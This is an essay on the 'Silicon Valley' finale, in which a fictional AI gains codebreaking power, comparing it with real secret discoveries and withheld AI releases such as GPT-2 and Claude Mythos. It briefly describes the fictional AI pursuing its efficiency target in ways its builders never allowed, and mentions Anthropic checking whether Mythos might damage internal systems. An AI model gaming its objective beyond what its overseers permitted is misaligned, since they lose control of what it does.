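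Omar Gallaga, writing for Book and Film Globe, objected to the plot itself, finding Richard's choice between saving the world and ending it too easy. Real companies more often have to repair a product that may be dangerous while trying to stay in business, which Richard never has to do. This is a good criticism, because although Richard wants to fix the network, Gilfoyle dismisses the idea in a few lines and nobody tries it.

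Other reviewers found the founders' honesty harder to believe than the codebreaking. Morrow wrote that a real chief executive who had created a monster would apologize and promise to do better. Richard killed his, which "may have been the least realistic event in the entire show." Engadget's *We need more tech satire like HBO's ‘Silicon Valley’* called the ending hopeful but not particularly realistic, "an aspirational fantasy" in an industry addicted to huge valuations. Earlier in the season, Richard also turns down an investor who offers $1 billion for a tenth of Pied Piper because of the data it could collect. Engadget could hardly imagine a real founder doing the same.

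Chappell, by contrast, thought the decision suited Richard. The series had long been about how far Richard would compromise his principles, and he had gone wrong several times and only just pulled back. But Chappell thought he would never let the world suffer for profit. These critics could all be right, since Chappell is judging one character rather than the industry, as Morrow and Engadget are.

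The critics also took the missing thumb drive more seriously than Berg did. Gallaga took the message to be that nobody should ever trust Richard with a secret or a technology that could destroy the world. He liked this scene best and wished recent seasons had more of its bite. Berg told Entertainment Weekly only that it seemed funny for the founders to create a "doomsday device" and for Richard to forget where he put it. The writers joked that a film could follow the search for the drive, but they had no plans to make one. Gallaga's reading doesn't depend on Berg's intent, though, because someone who loses the only copy of a doomsday device is a bad person to leave in charge of one.

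### Is technology ethics a joke?

The last season makes fun of technology ethics several times. In the episode "Tethics", Gavin Belson reinvents himself as a champion of ethical technology, and in the finale Richard holds an ethics chair named after Gavin. Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, objected to this treatment in a Slate article that Primetimer excerpts.

Wolff thought the series was right to attack "toothless and feel-good" talk about ethics, and right that vague principles can take the place of real change. But she thought it was wrong to dismiss the principles themselves as nonsense. In her view, if they are too vague to affect what companies do, people should make them "concrete, real, and enforceable".

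Admati approached the same problem through corporate law. She told Stanford Report that mission statements are often "cheap talk" that can cover up harmful actions. When a company breaks the law or causes harm, the senior people who could have prevented it often escape responsibility.

Winstein puts more weight on the engineers. People don't think about the software that helps fly their plane, or the systems behind credit records and the electricity grid, until they go wrong. He therefore teaches his students that "the choices that engineers make matter, even if people don't know", which closely describes the founders' position.

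Winstein's class on the whiteboard makes the final scene less dismissive of ethics than Wolff's criticism suggests. Richard ends up teaching ethics after sacrificing his company's launch on ethical grounds. But he also hides the most important thing he knows about the subject from his students.

Dinesh's decision to have the others take away his access is the best support for Wolff's side. He stops relying on principle and accepts a rule that others can enforce. Nobody sets such a rule for the company. A binding requirement to let an outside expert examine the network before launch, for example, would have kept five people from deciding alone what to tell the world about its encryption.

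### Fans, engineers and AI safety researchers

Viewers argued mostly about where the code went. On the Straight Dope board, some thought Monica had taken the drive to the NSA. Others suggested that Gilfoyle and Dinesh had used the code to start their security firm, or that Jian-Yang had it. The episode doesn't directly support any of these theories, but all of them depend on someone who knew Richard being willing to take the code.

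Others disliked the direction of the plot. One contributor to the same discussion complained that the last episodes had become full-blown science fiction, with an out-of-control AI "doing impossible mathematics". Another thought the ending was over-engineered to force its conclusion. A reader of The A.V. Club wanted the AI's discovery to come in the season's first episode, so the audience could watch the characters deal with it for longer. A full season might also have left room for options the founders never discuss, such as warning somebody.

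Few engineers or AI safety researchers have written about the finale at length. Two exceptions are Fortnow's post weighing broken encryption against a cure for cancer and Manoske's thread on the mathematics in the background. In a brief comment under an online clip of Gilfoyle's warning, a viewer argued that if one AI could crack encryption, another would soon do it too, so the founders had only postponed the disaster.

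On a forum where many AI safety researchers write, another viewer recognized several of the field's ideas in the plot. One was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The founders measured PiperNet by its efficiency, and the AI increased that efficiency in a way they would never have allowed. The viewer also thought of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Like the founders, Petrov had to make a decision affecting millions without being certain he was right.

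This viewer hoped the show would make people in the industry take AI safety more seriously and see giving up personal gain to protect humanity as a virtue, but expected only a small effect. There is no good evidence of even a small one. The documented influence is mainly that of researchers on the writers. In an earlier season, for example, Gilfoyle decides to help an AI company because of Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who didn't help to create it. TheWrap's *‘Silicon Valley’ Fact Check* explained to viewers that this was a real idea. It started on the forum LessWrong in 2010, years before the episode.

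### The finale in 2026

Judge and Berg looked back at the series in The Ankler's *'Silicon Valley' Creators* (2026). Judge said that people might find it more relevant now because of "all that's going on with AI". Berg talked more about the people who sell AI. The show's premise had always been that technology companies claim to be improving the world while their leaders are ruthless capitalists. Now, he said, "I don't think anyone's even pretending anymore."

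That makes Richard's sacrifice look even more like a fantasy than it did to reviewers in 2019. It also weakens the satire, which needs a gap between what executives say and what they do. Berg calls the present situation "beyond satire". Fans have pressed Judge to revive the series, but The Information reports that he has flatly refused.

Events came closer to the plot over the last weekend of November 2026, when rumors spread that AI companies had found a polynomial-time way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, quotes a social media post warning that anyone would be able to sign web traffic as if they were a certificate authority. Gilfoyle could have given the same warning about discrete logarithms in the finale. Anthropic's papers on November 30 instead described an attack on certain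 lattice problems that needs quantum computers nobody has built yet. The American agencies' warning about cryptography in current use came within days but concerned separate discoveries.

The autumn's cryptography breakthroughs obviously resemble "Exit Event", but published comparisons are hard to find. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* compared them to the plot of the murder mystery film *Knives Out* because the clues came out one at a time. Employees posted vague hints, and researchers said they had seen the findings. In the episode, Pied Piper's founders filled several cities with rats because they wanted to prevent this kind of speculation, which they feared.

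## Earlier discoveries that were deliberately kept secret

Governments and companies have kept real discoveries secret for longer than the ten years in "Exit Event". In the 1970s, British cryptographers hid the invention of public-key cryptography, while IBM and the NSA hid a powerful way of attacking ciphers. In 1939 and 1940, physicists tried to hide what they knew about nuclear chain reactions. Like Pied Piper's founders, they all had to judge how long secrecy would delay others from making the same discovery, but none of them faked a failure.

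### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) intercepts foreign messages and protects the government's own. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the huge number of secret keys they needed. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone at the agency, including himself, thought two people had to share a secret before they could communicate securely.

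A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed James Ellis's mind about whether the sender of a secret message needs a key. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver knew what he had added and could subtract it. The caller needed no key because the receiver took part in the scrambling. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and one night in bed he found a proof that it could.

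His January 1970 report showed only that such a system, which he called non-secret encryption, was possible in principle, using look-up tables far too large to build. Clifford Cocks found the first practical version in November 1973, when he had been at GCHQ for less than six weeks. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, his mentor described the problem to him one afternoon, and he worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening.

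Cocks's method is essentially the RSA system. The receiver picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 7, and announces only their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power 35, modulo 35, and gets 18. The receiver raises 18 to the power 11, modulo 35, and gets 2 back. She finds the 11 from her primes: 35 × 11 is 385, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1), or 24. An eavesdropper can factor 35 and do the same, but with a real key he would have to factor a number hundreds of digits long.

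Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, proposed a different scheme two months later in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). He later simplified it into the exchange of powers that Richard and Monica used in the example with 23. He described this version in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), where he estimated that a small computer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He also admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he couldn't prove the method was secure.

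GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its intelligence allies but didn't use it. The research was meant to save money, and the method would have needed slow, expensive special hardware.

Meanwhile, outsiders were catching up. Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, but they did not yet have a practical method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the NSA, Ellis assured his colleagues in a classified paper that July that the two had little idea how to find one, but they found one the following month. In October, Andrew Arenth of the NSA wrote a memo concluding that the idea was no longer secret, and the Americans' paper appeared in November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in April 1977. Cocks learned of it while reading *Scientific American* over lunch.

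Ellis's mistake matters for anyone in the founders' position because he understood the problem better than almost anyone and still misjudged how close two outsiders were to solving it. Diffie and Hellman had started from the same practical difficulty as GCHQ: how to distribute keys to many users of a network. Rivals trying to make a decentralized network run faster would likewise have a reason to repeat Richard's experiment.

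GCHQ kept quiet about its part for another 20 years, although by then the only secret left was that it had been first. Rumors spread anyway. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis replied, "that is what you did." Academics who worked with Cocks asked him about it too. In 1997 Cocks was due to give a talk on a new idea in public-key cryptography, and GCHQ decided to declassify his early work so that he wouldn't have to dodge questions.

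Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) dates the release of Ellis's history to 1 December 1997. Ellis had died six days earlier. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel. Because the work was secret for so long, there is still some confusion about who did what. *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, an official NSA tribute, credits Ellis with the factoring method that Ellis attributed to Cocks.

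GCHQ hid a way to protect messages, while Pied Piper's founders hide a way to break them, so the two secrets carry different risks. But GCHQ's allies also expected harm from publication. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned that "many dangers lie ahead" and that the agency would lose its technical advantage as outsiders learned more. Bomgardner, a historian writing for the agency, writes that the NSA went on doing its job successfully, often with help from academics such as Diffie. That isn't a neutral judgment, but public-key cryptography clearly made online shopping and banking much safer.

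### IBM, the NSA and the attack on DES

The discovery most like the AI's was differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking many ciphers. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES, explained what the team had known about differential cryptanalysis in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

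DES scrambles each 64-bit block of a message in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, it combines half of the block with part of the key by flipping each bit where the key has a 1. It then looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes and mixes the output into the other half.

An attacker who follows a single message through the rounds soon loses track of its bits, because he doesn't know which ones the key has flipped. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this by following the difference between two messages. If four bits of one message are 1011 and the same four bits of another are 0111, they differ in the first two places. The key 0110 turns them into 1101 and 0001, which also differ in the first two places. Any other key would leave the same difference, since it flips the same bits in both messages.

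The S-boxes do change the difference, but they produce some output differences more often than others. Each S-box takes in six bits and outputs four, so there are 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference and 16 possible output differences. An even spread would produce each output difference twice, but in one of Coppersmith's examples, a single output difference occurs eight times. The attacker works out the most likely differences from round to round, then has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages until one pair appears to have followed that whole sequence, which gives him clues to the key.

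IBM's designers made sure that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and that a small difference would spread to several S-boxes. The best path left for an attacker has a probability of 35 in 8,192 for every two rounds. In the strongest attack that Coppersmith describes, the path has to hold for 12 rounds, which has a probability of (35/8,192)^6, or about one in 160 trillion. The attacker would therefore need the machine to encrypt roughly 160 trillion blocks of his choosing, which is more than a million gigabytes of data.

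The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided that explaining the S-boxes would reveal the attack, and that other countries could then catch up with the United States in cryptography. In September 1976 Hellman, Diffie and five colleagues reported several of the design rules after studying the published tables, but researchers working in the open took more than a decade to discover the attack the rules were meant to stop.

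Coppersmith says that the unexplained tables concealed a strength, not the deliberate weakness that many people suspected, and later attacks on DES support him. An encyclopedia entry in the offline library SolarSPELL quotes an internal NSA history, according to which the agency helped to strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made DES easier to break. The two sides settled on 56 bits, which left 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 would have.

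The open discovery came in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on the attack that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated that he could break an eight-round version of DES, but he didn't explain how. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed, including *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, which reported breaking eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. IBM's team had known about the attack since at least 1974, so the secret had lasted about 16 years.

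Nobody in "Exit Event" considers fixing the weakness without revealing it, as IBM did with DES. IBM's fix protected DES users long before the public knew about the attack. IBM could do this easily because it was still designing the cipher. The founders would have had to change systems that other people had already installed. No adjustment to elliptic curves would stop a fast method for discrete logarithms, so the world would have to replace them.

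Dinesh and Gilfoyle's security firm could have urged every customer to move to post-quantum encryption, citing the threat from quantum computers and never mentioning PiperNet. This would have protected fewer people than a warning to NIST, but it would have given rivals no clue.

Fixing a weakness in secret leaves other designers exposed to it. NTT's designers didn't know about the attack, and both den Boer and Murphy used it to break versions of their cipher. The secrecy also meant that few people could check the work of IBM's team, which missed something. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui, an outsider, found linear cryptanalysis, an attack on DES that needs less text than the earlier one and works with whatever text the machine encrypts. Linear cryptanalysis was still impractical, but Coppersmith recalls no rule in the original design that fully addressed it, and he says a stricter rule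 would have made DES more resistant.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

Nuclear physicists made the most ambitious attempt to hide a discovery, and at first they failed. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may release new neutrons. If these split more than one further nucleus on average, they start a growing chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

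News that German chemists had split uranium reached New York in January 1939. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments without mentioning secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently that month.

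On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan from Szilard's allies. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would delay printing them until it was safe. Authors would still get credit for being first, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies. Leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but agreed to try.

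Joliot's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the discovery in February. But that report concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. The French also worried that they would lose credit and funding if others published first. The next day Joliot cabled that his final advice was to publish. He explained in his letters with Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question.

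Pied Piper's silence has the same weakness, but at least Szilard knew whom he had to persuade. The founders can't ask other companies to stop looking for something without telling them it exists.

Joliot's next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each split nucleus releases three or four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry about it, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Szilard had feared that publication would draw governments' attention to uranium in this way.

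Physicists in America had more success in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner to delay a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. In June Gregory Breit began asking journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published on the subject, although the government had not ordered this.

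In April 1940 Szilard drafted a letter to Joliot about reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and continuing the work in secret. He thought this was a reason to reconsider delaying their own papers. Szilard took Germany's silence as a sign that the subject was important, which gives some historical support to the founders' fear about an unexplained cancellation.

### Did a secret about graphite mislead Germany?

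One result that American physicists withheld in 1940 may have left Germany pursuing a harder route to a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. The moderator must not absorb too many neutrons. Graphite was far easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water.

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, came to agree with Szilard, and Fermi kept the result secret.

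In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. Germany concentrated on heavy water, never obtained enough of it, and never built a working reactor. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure, which Pegram had decided to withhold, might conceivably have corrected Germany's mistake about graphite and changed the course of the war.

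*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account. Physicists use millibarns to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, and a German calculation had found that a reactor could work only if the figure for carbon was 7.8 or less. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite. He attributed 1.7 of this to impurities and the remaining 7.5, give or take 1, to the carbon itself. A modern simulation gives about 3.15 for pure carbon. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think he reached it through errors that happened to cancel out. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

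Bothe's main problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can spoil graphite. To measure the impurities, he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash. Much of the boron escaped during the burning, so he mistakenly attributed the boron's neutron absorption to the carbon. Fermi burned graphite within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled, because his ash absorbed less than half of what he expected. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* describes the two men's results as equally pessimistic.

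In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported that Bothe's graphite did contain boron. The German army knew this by February 1942 but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest priority in war production. Germany had lost its supply of American coke in 1940 and needed its remaining coke for steel.

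This is strong evidence that publishing Fermi's figure would not by itself have given Germany a graphite reactor, though the secrecy may still have had some effect. If Bothe had seen the figure, he would have had reason to suspect his sample a few months before Hanle did, and Germany might have started looking for cleaner coke while it still expected a short war. But Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist on the project, had already predicted a value of 3 in 1939, so Fermi's result would have confirmed an existing estimate. At most, the secrecy probably delayed the German project.

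Germany's larger decision didn't depend on graphite. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarizes the historian Mark Walker's explanation that German scientists and officials didn't expect anyone to build nuclear weapons in time for the war. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the conversation in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), warns against reading too much into it because some of the physicists didn't take part and the German project had shared information poorly.

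The graphite case also supports a faked failure less than it first appears to. Columbia's physicists kept quiet months before Bothe's test, so they couldn't have been trying to exploit his mistake. Bothe concluded from his own experiment that graphite wouldn't work. Pied Piper's rivals would have to draw the same kind of conclusion from someone else's failed launch, after seeing PiperNet succeed at RussFest. They could also run their own test, and it might work.

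### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found or revealed openly | Time between | Insiders' part made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography in principle | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 1997 |
| Encryption based on exchanging powers | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | 1997 |
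| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |
| Carbon's low absorption of neutrons | Spring 1940 | August 1945 | About 5 years | 1945 |

The four cryptographic discoveries stayed secret until outsiders rediscovered them. The Americans revealed the fifth, the bomb, themselves by using it and then publishing an account of how they had built it. The gap between secret discovery and rediscovery averages about seven years for the four cryptographic cases, a little shorter than the ten years assumed in the worked example about PiperNet. But three of the four come from the same small group at GCHQ, so they provide much less evidence than four independent cases would.

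Insiders kept these secrets better than Pied Piper's founders could expect to. Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, and there were also several consultants. If each of the ten had a 98 percent chance of keeping quiet in any one year, the chance of all ten doing so from 1974 to 1988 would be only about 6 percent, so they must have been more reliable than that or very lucky. They also worked for a large company that had agreed with the NSA to keep quiet, while the founders have no employer after Pied Piper collapses.

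The gaps might be shorter today. Cocks remembers that in the early 1970s hardly anyone outside government took a professional interest in cryptography. By 2019 it was a large academic field, and by 2026 AI systems were finding weaknesses too. But the AI's method may be much harder to rediscover than anything in the table, since mathematicians hadn't found it in decades of trying.

These cases can't show how often secrecy works, because we know about them only through rediscovery or disclosure. If an agency found something in 1975 that nobody else has found since, it isn't in the table, and including it would lengthen the average gap. Other missing discoveries would shorten the average, for example if a foreign agency found differential cryptanalysis in 1976 and also said nothing. Even people who know where to look can't always find out what is missing. After Coppersmith's account appeared,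 Shamir challenged him to say he had found no stronger attack on DES since. According to Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Coppersmith chose not to answer.

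## AI products that companies built and then held back

The cryptographers at GCHQ and the physicists at Columbia kept research findings to themselves, whereas Pied Piper's founders destroy a finished product days before its launch. In the nearest real cases, technology companies built something, worried about releasing it, and held it back for weeks or years. OpenAI did this with a language model in 2019, Google and Facebook with face recognition, and Anthropic with a chatbot in 2022 and a model skilled at hacking in 2026.

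### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could write paragraphs of coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that it had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given "the cat sat on the", such a model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-2 could also summarize passages and answer questions without specific training for either task.

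OpenAI worried that people might misuse this fluency. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the decision, lists fake news, impersonation emails, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore published a smaller version, with fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and held back the full one. Over nine months it released larger versions one at a time, while its staff and outside partners studied the harm each version might do.

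| Release date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the last release on the day it happened, 33 days before "Exit Event" aired.

The delay cost OpenAI little money, because it had nothing for sale in 2019. But OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers, who usually share their trained models so that others can test them. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who study language software had mostly disapproved. Some called GPT-2 nothing special and thought OpenAI was seeking media hype.

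Researchers were still arguing in August 2019 about OpenAI's decision to hold back its full language model. Some considered it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare, while Jack Clark of OpenAI defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* also supported it, arguing that AI research can keep making progress only if researchers consider how people might misuse what they release.

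Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted in its six-month review that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 but held back the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and Etzioni's own institute built a similar program called GROVER and initially kept its large versions private.

Others set out to copy GPT-2. Early that summer Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version and announced that he would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

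By then OpenAI had been withholding its full model, a data hazard in Bostrom's terms, for 189 days. But it had already disclosed what Bostrom calls an idea hazard by publishing its method and showing that it worked at that size. Gokaslan and Cohen could catch up quickly because they only had to collect similar text and rent the computers.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but it had found some reasons for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideological movements and found that extremists could use it to produce propaganda. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public.

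OpenAI also released a detector that recognized the full GPT-2 model's writing about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI thought that rate was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. If a newspaper checked 10,000 articles, 100 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector was right about 95 percent of each kind, it would catch 95 of GPT-2's articles but also flag 495 that people wrote.

The lack of known misuse suggests that OpenAI overestimated the danger of this model. The best evidence is that Gokaslan and Cohen's copy was public for almost eleven weeks before the official release, and OpenAI found no harm from it. But OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, and misuse of a program that imitates human writing is hard to spot.

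Staged release also works only while the developer controls every copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Somebody leaked the model's weights (its parameters) 12 days later. PiperNet would have been even harder to release in stages, because its software has to be on users' phones to work.

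### Face recognition

OpenAI eventually released the model it had withheld. Google built a tool for identifying strangers before 2011 but has never offered one to the public. Eric Schmidt, then its chairman, told a conference in 2011 that this was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. He worried that people might combine it with mobile phone tracking.

Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), found that Facebook had built something similar. In early 2017, an engineer, Tommer Leyvand, wore a phone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap during a meeting at the company's headquarters. When he looked at a colleague, the phone spoke the colleague's name. Facebook kept the tool secret and didn't release it.

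Face recognition software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, chosen so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a stranger's photo gives (0.20, 0.90), and the database contains Anna at (0.25, 0.88) and Ben at (0.70, 0.10). The stranger is about 0.05 away from Anna and 0.94 away from Ben, so the software identifies the stranger as Anna. It can identify only people whose photos are already in the database. This gave Facebook a large advantage, because its users had spent years labeling pictures of their friends.

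Holding the tool back probably cost both companies far less than a launch might have. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before recording the geometry of their faces and sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation. A tool that identified a million people in Illinois without their consent could cost its maker $1 billion. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under this law over a much milder feature, which suggested whom to tag in a photo. Facebook shut that feature down in November 2021 and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people.

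By then a start-up had built what the two giants wouldn't release. In January 2020, six weeks after "Exit Event" aired, Hill revealed that Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photos from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and see other photos of that person, with links to the pages they came from. The company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year.

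Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, built on published academic research, and his main addition was a willingness to collect the photos. Google and Facebook's restraint therefore failed in the way the unilateralist's curse predicts, with the least worried developer deciding for everybody. Their restraint may still have delayed the technology by several years, and it kept the tool away from the billions of people who use their products.

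Lawsuits and regulators have since restricted Clearview but have not shut it down. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses and individuals in the United States. It continued to sell to the police, and by 2023 its database had grown to more than 30 billion images. Another face search engine, PimEyes, sells subscriptions to anyone.

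In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected PimEyes to camera glasses made by Meta, formerly Facebook. Their program identified strangers on the street and looked up their addresses. Meta had not built this function into the glasses, but in February 2026, nine years after Leyvand's hat, The New York Times reported that the company planned to add a version of the face recognition it had once held back. The feature was known inside Meta as Name Tag. According to the newspaper, an internal document from 2025 suggested launching it during political upheaval, when the groups likely to object would be busy with other things.

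### Claude in 2022

When Anthropic first delayed a release, it was less worried about what people would do with its chatbot than about how competitors would react. Former OpenAI employees, including Clark and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had founded the company in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company generally didn't want to speed up AI progress, and Amodei has since said it feared setting off a race.

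OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and competition began anyway. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. By the time Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, ChatGPT was the name most people knew. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed.

No one can say how much Anthropic lost by holding Claude back. An earlier launch might have made Claude the famous chatbot, but Anthropic was a young company and might have struggled to serve a sudden surge of users. The benefit is also hard to measure. At most, the decision delayed the public's first encounter with a capable chatbot by about half a year.

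Google also held back a chatbot, LaMDA, which it showed in 2021 but didn't let the public use. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind it, were frustrated by this caution and left that year to found their own chatbot company, Character.AI. Pied Piper similarly lost the people who knew how to build its product when it collapsed.

Anthropic's 2022 delay is the closest of these cases to the founders' option of quietly cancelling. The company gave no public explanation at the time and didn't need one, because hardly anyone outside it had seen the chatbot. Pied Piper, by contrast, had already shown a festival crowd of about 20,000 that PiperNet worked.

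### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Four years later Anthropic held back another model, this time with a public announcement. On 24 February 2026 it gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, the company spent 24 hours before doing so checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a step it had never taken before. In later tests, the model, working on its own, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

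On 7 April Anthropic announced that it wouldn't offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for defense, by finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and open-source software before attackers had anything similar.

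The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

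Anthropic published details of flaws that the software's maintainers had fixed. For many others, it published only a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a document but nobody can turn back into the document. Once a fix is available, Anthropic can release the full description, and readers can check that it produces the same fingerprint. This proves that the company knew about the flaw in April without telling attackers where it was. The founders could have used a hash to prove later when they had discovered their codebreaking method, although they would first have needed someone to hold the fingerprint.

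Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview mainly because the skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers. Its own rules didn't require this. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company must take as its models become more capable, but a footnote in the system card says the policy wasn't the reason for withholding the model. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from the model as low.

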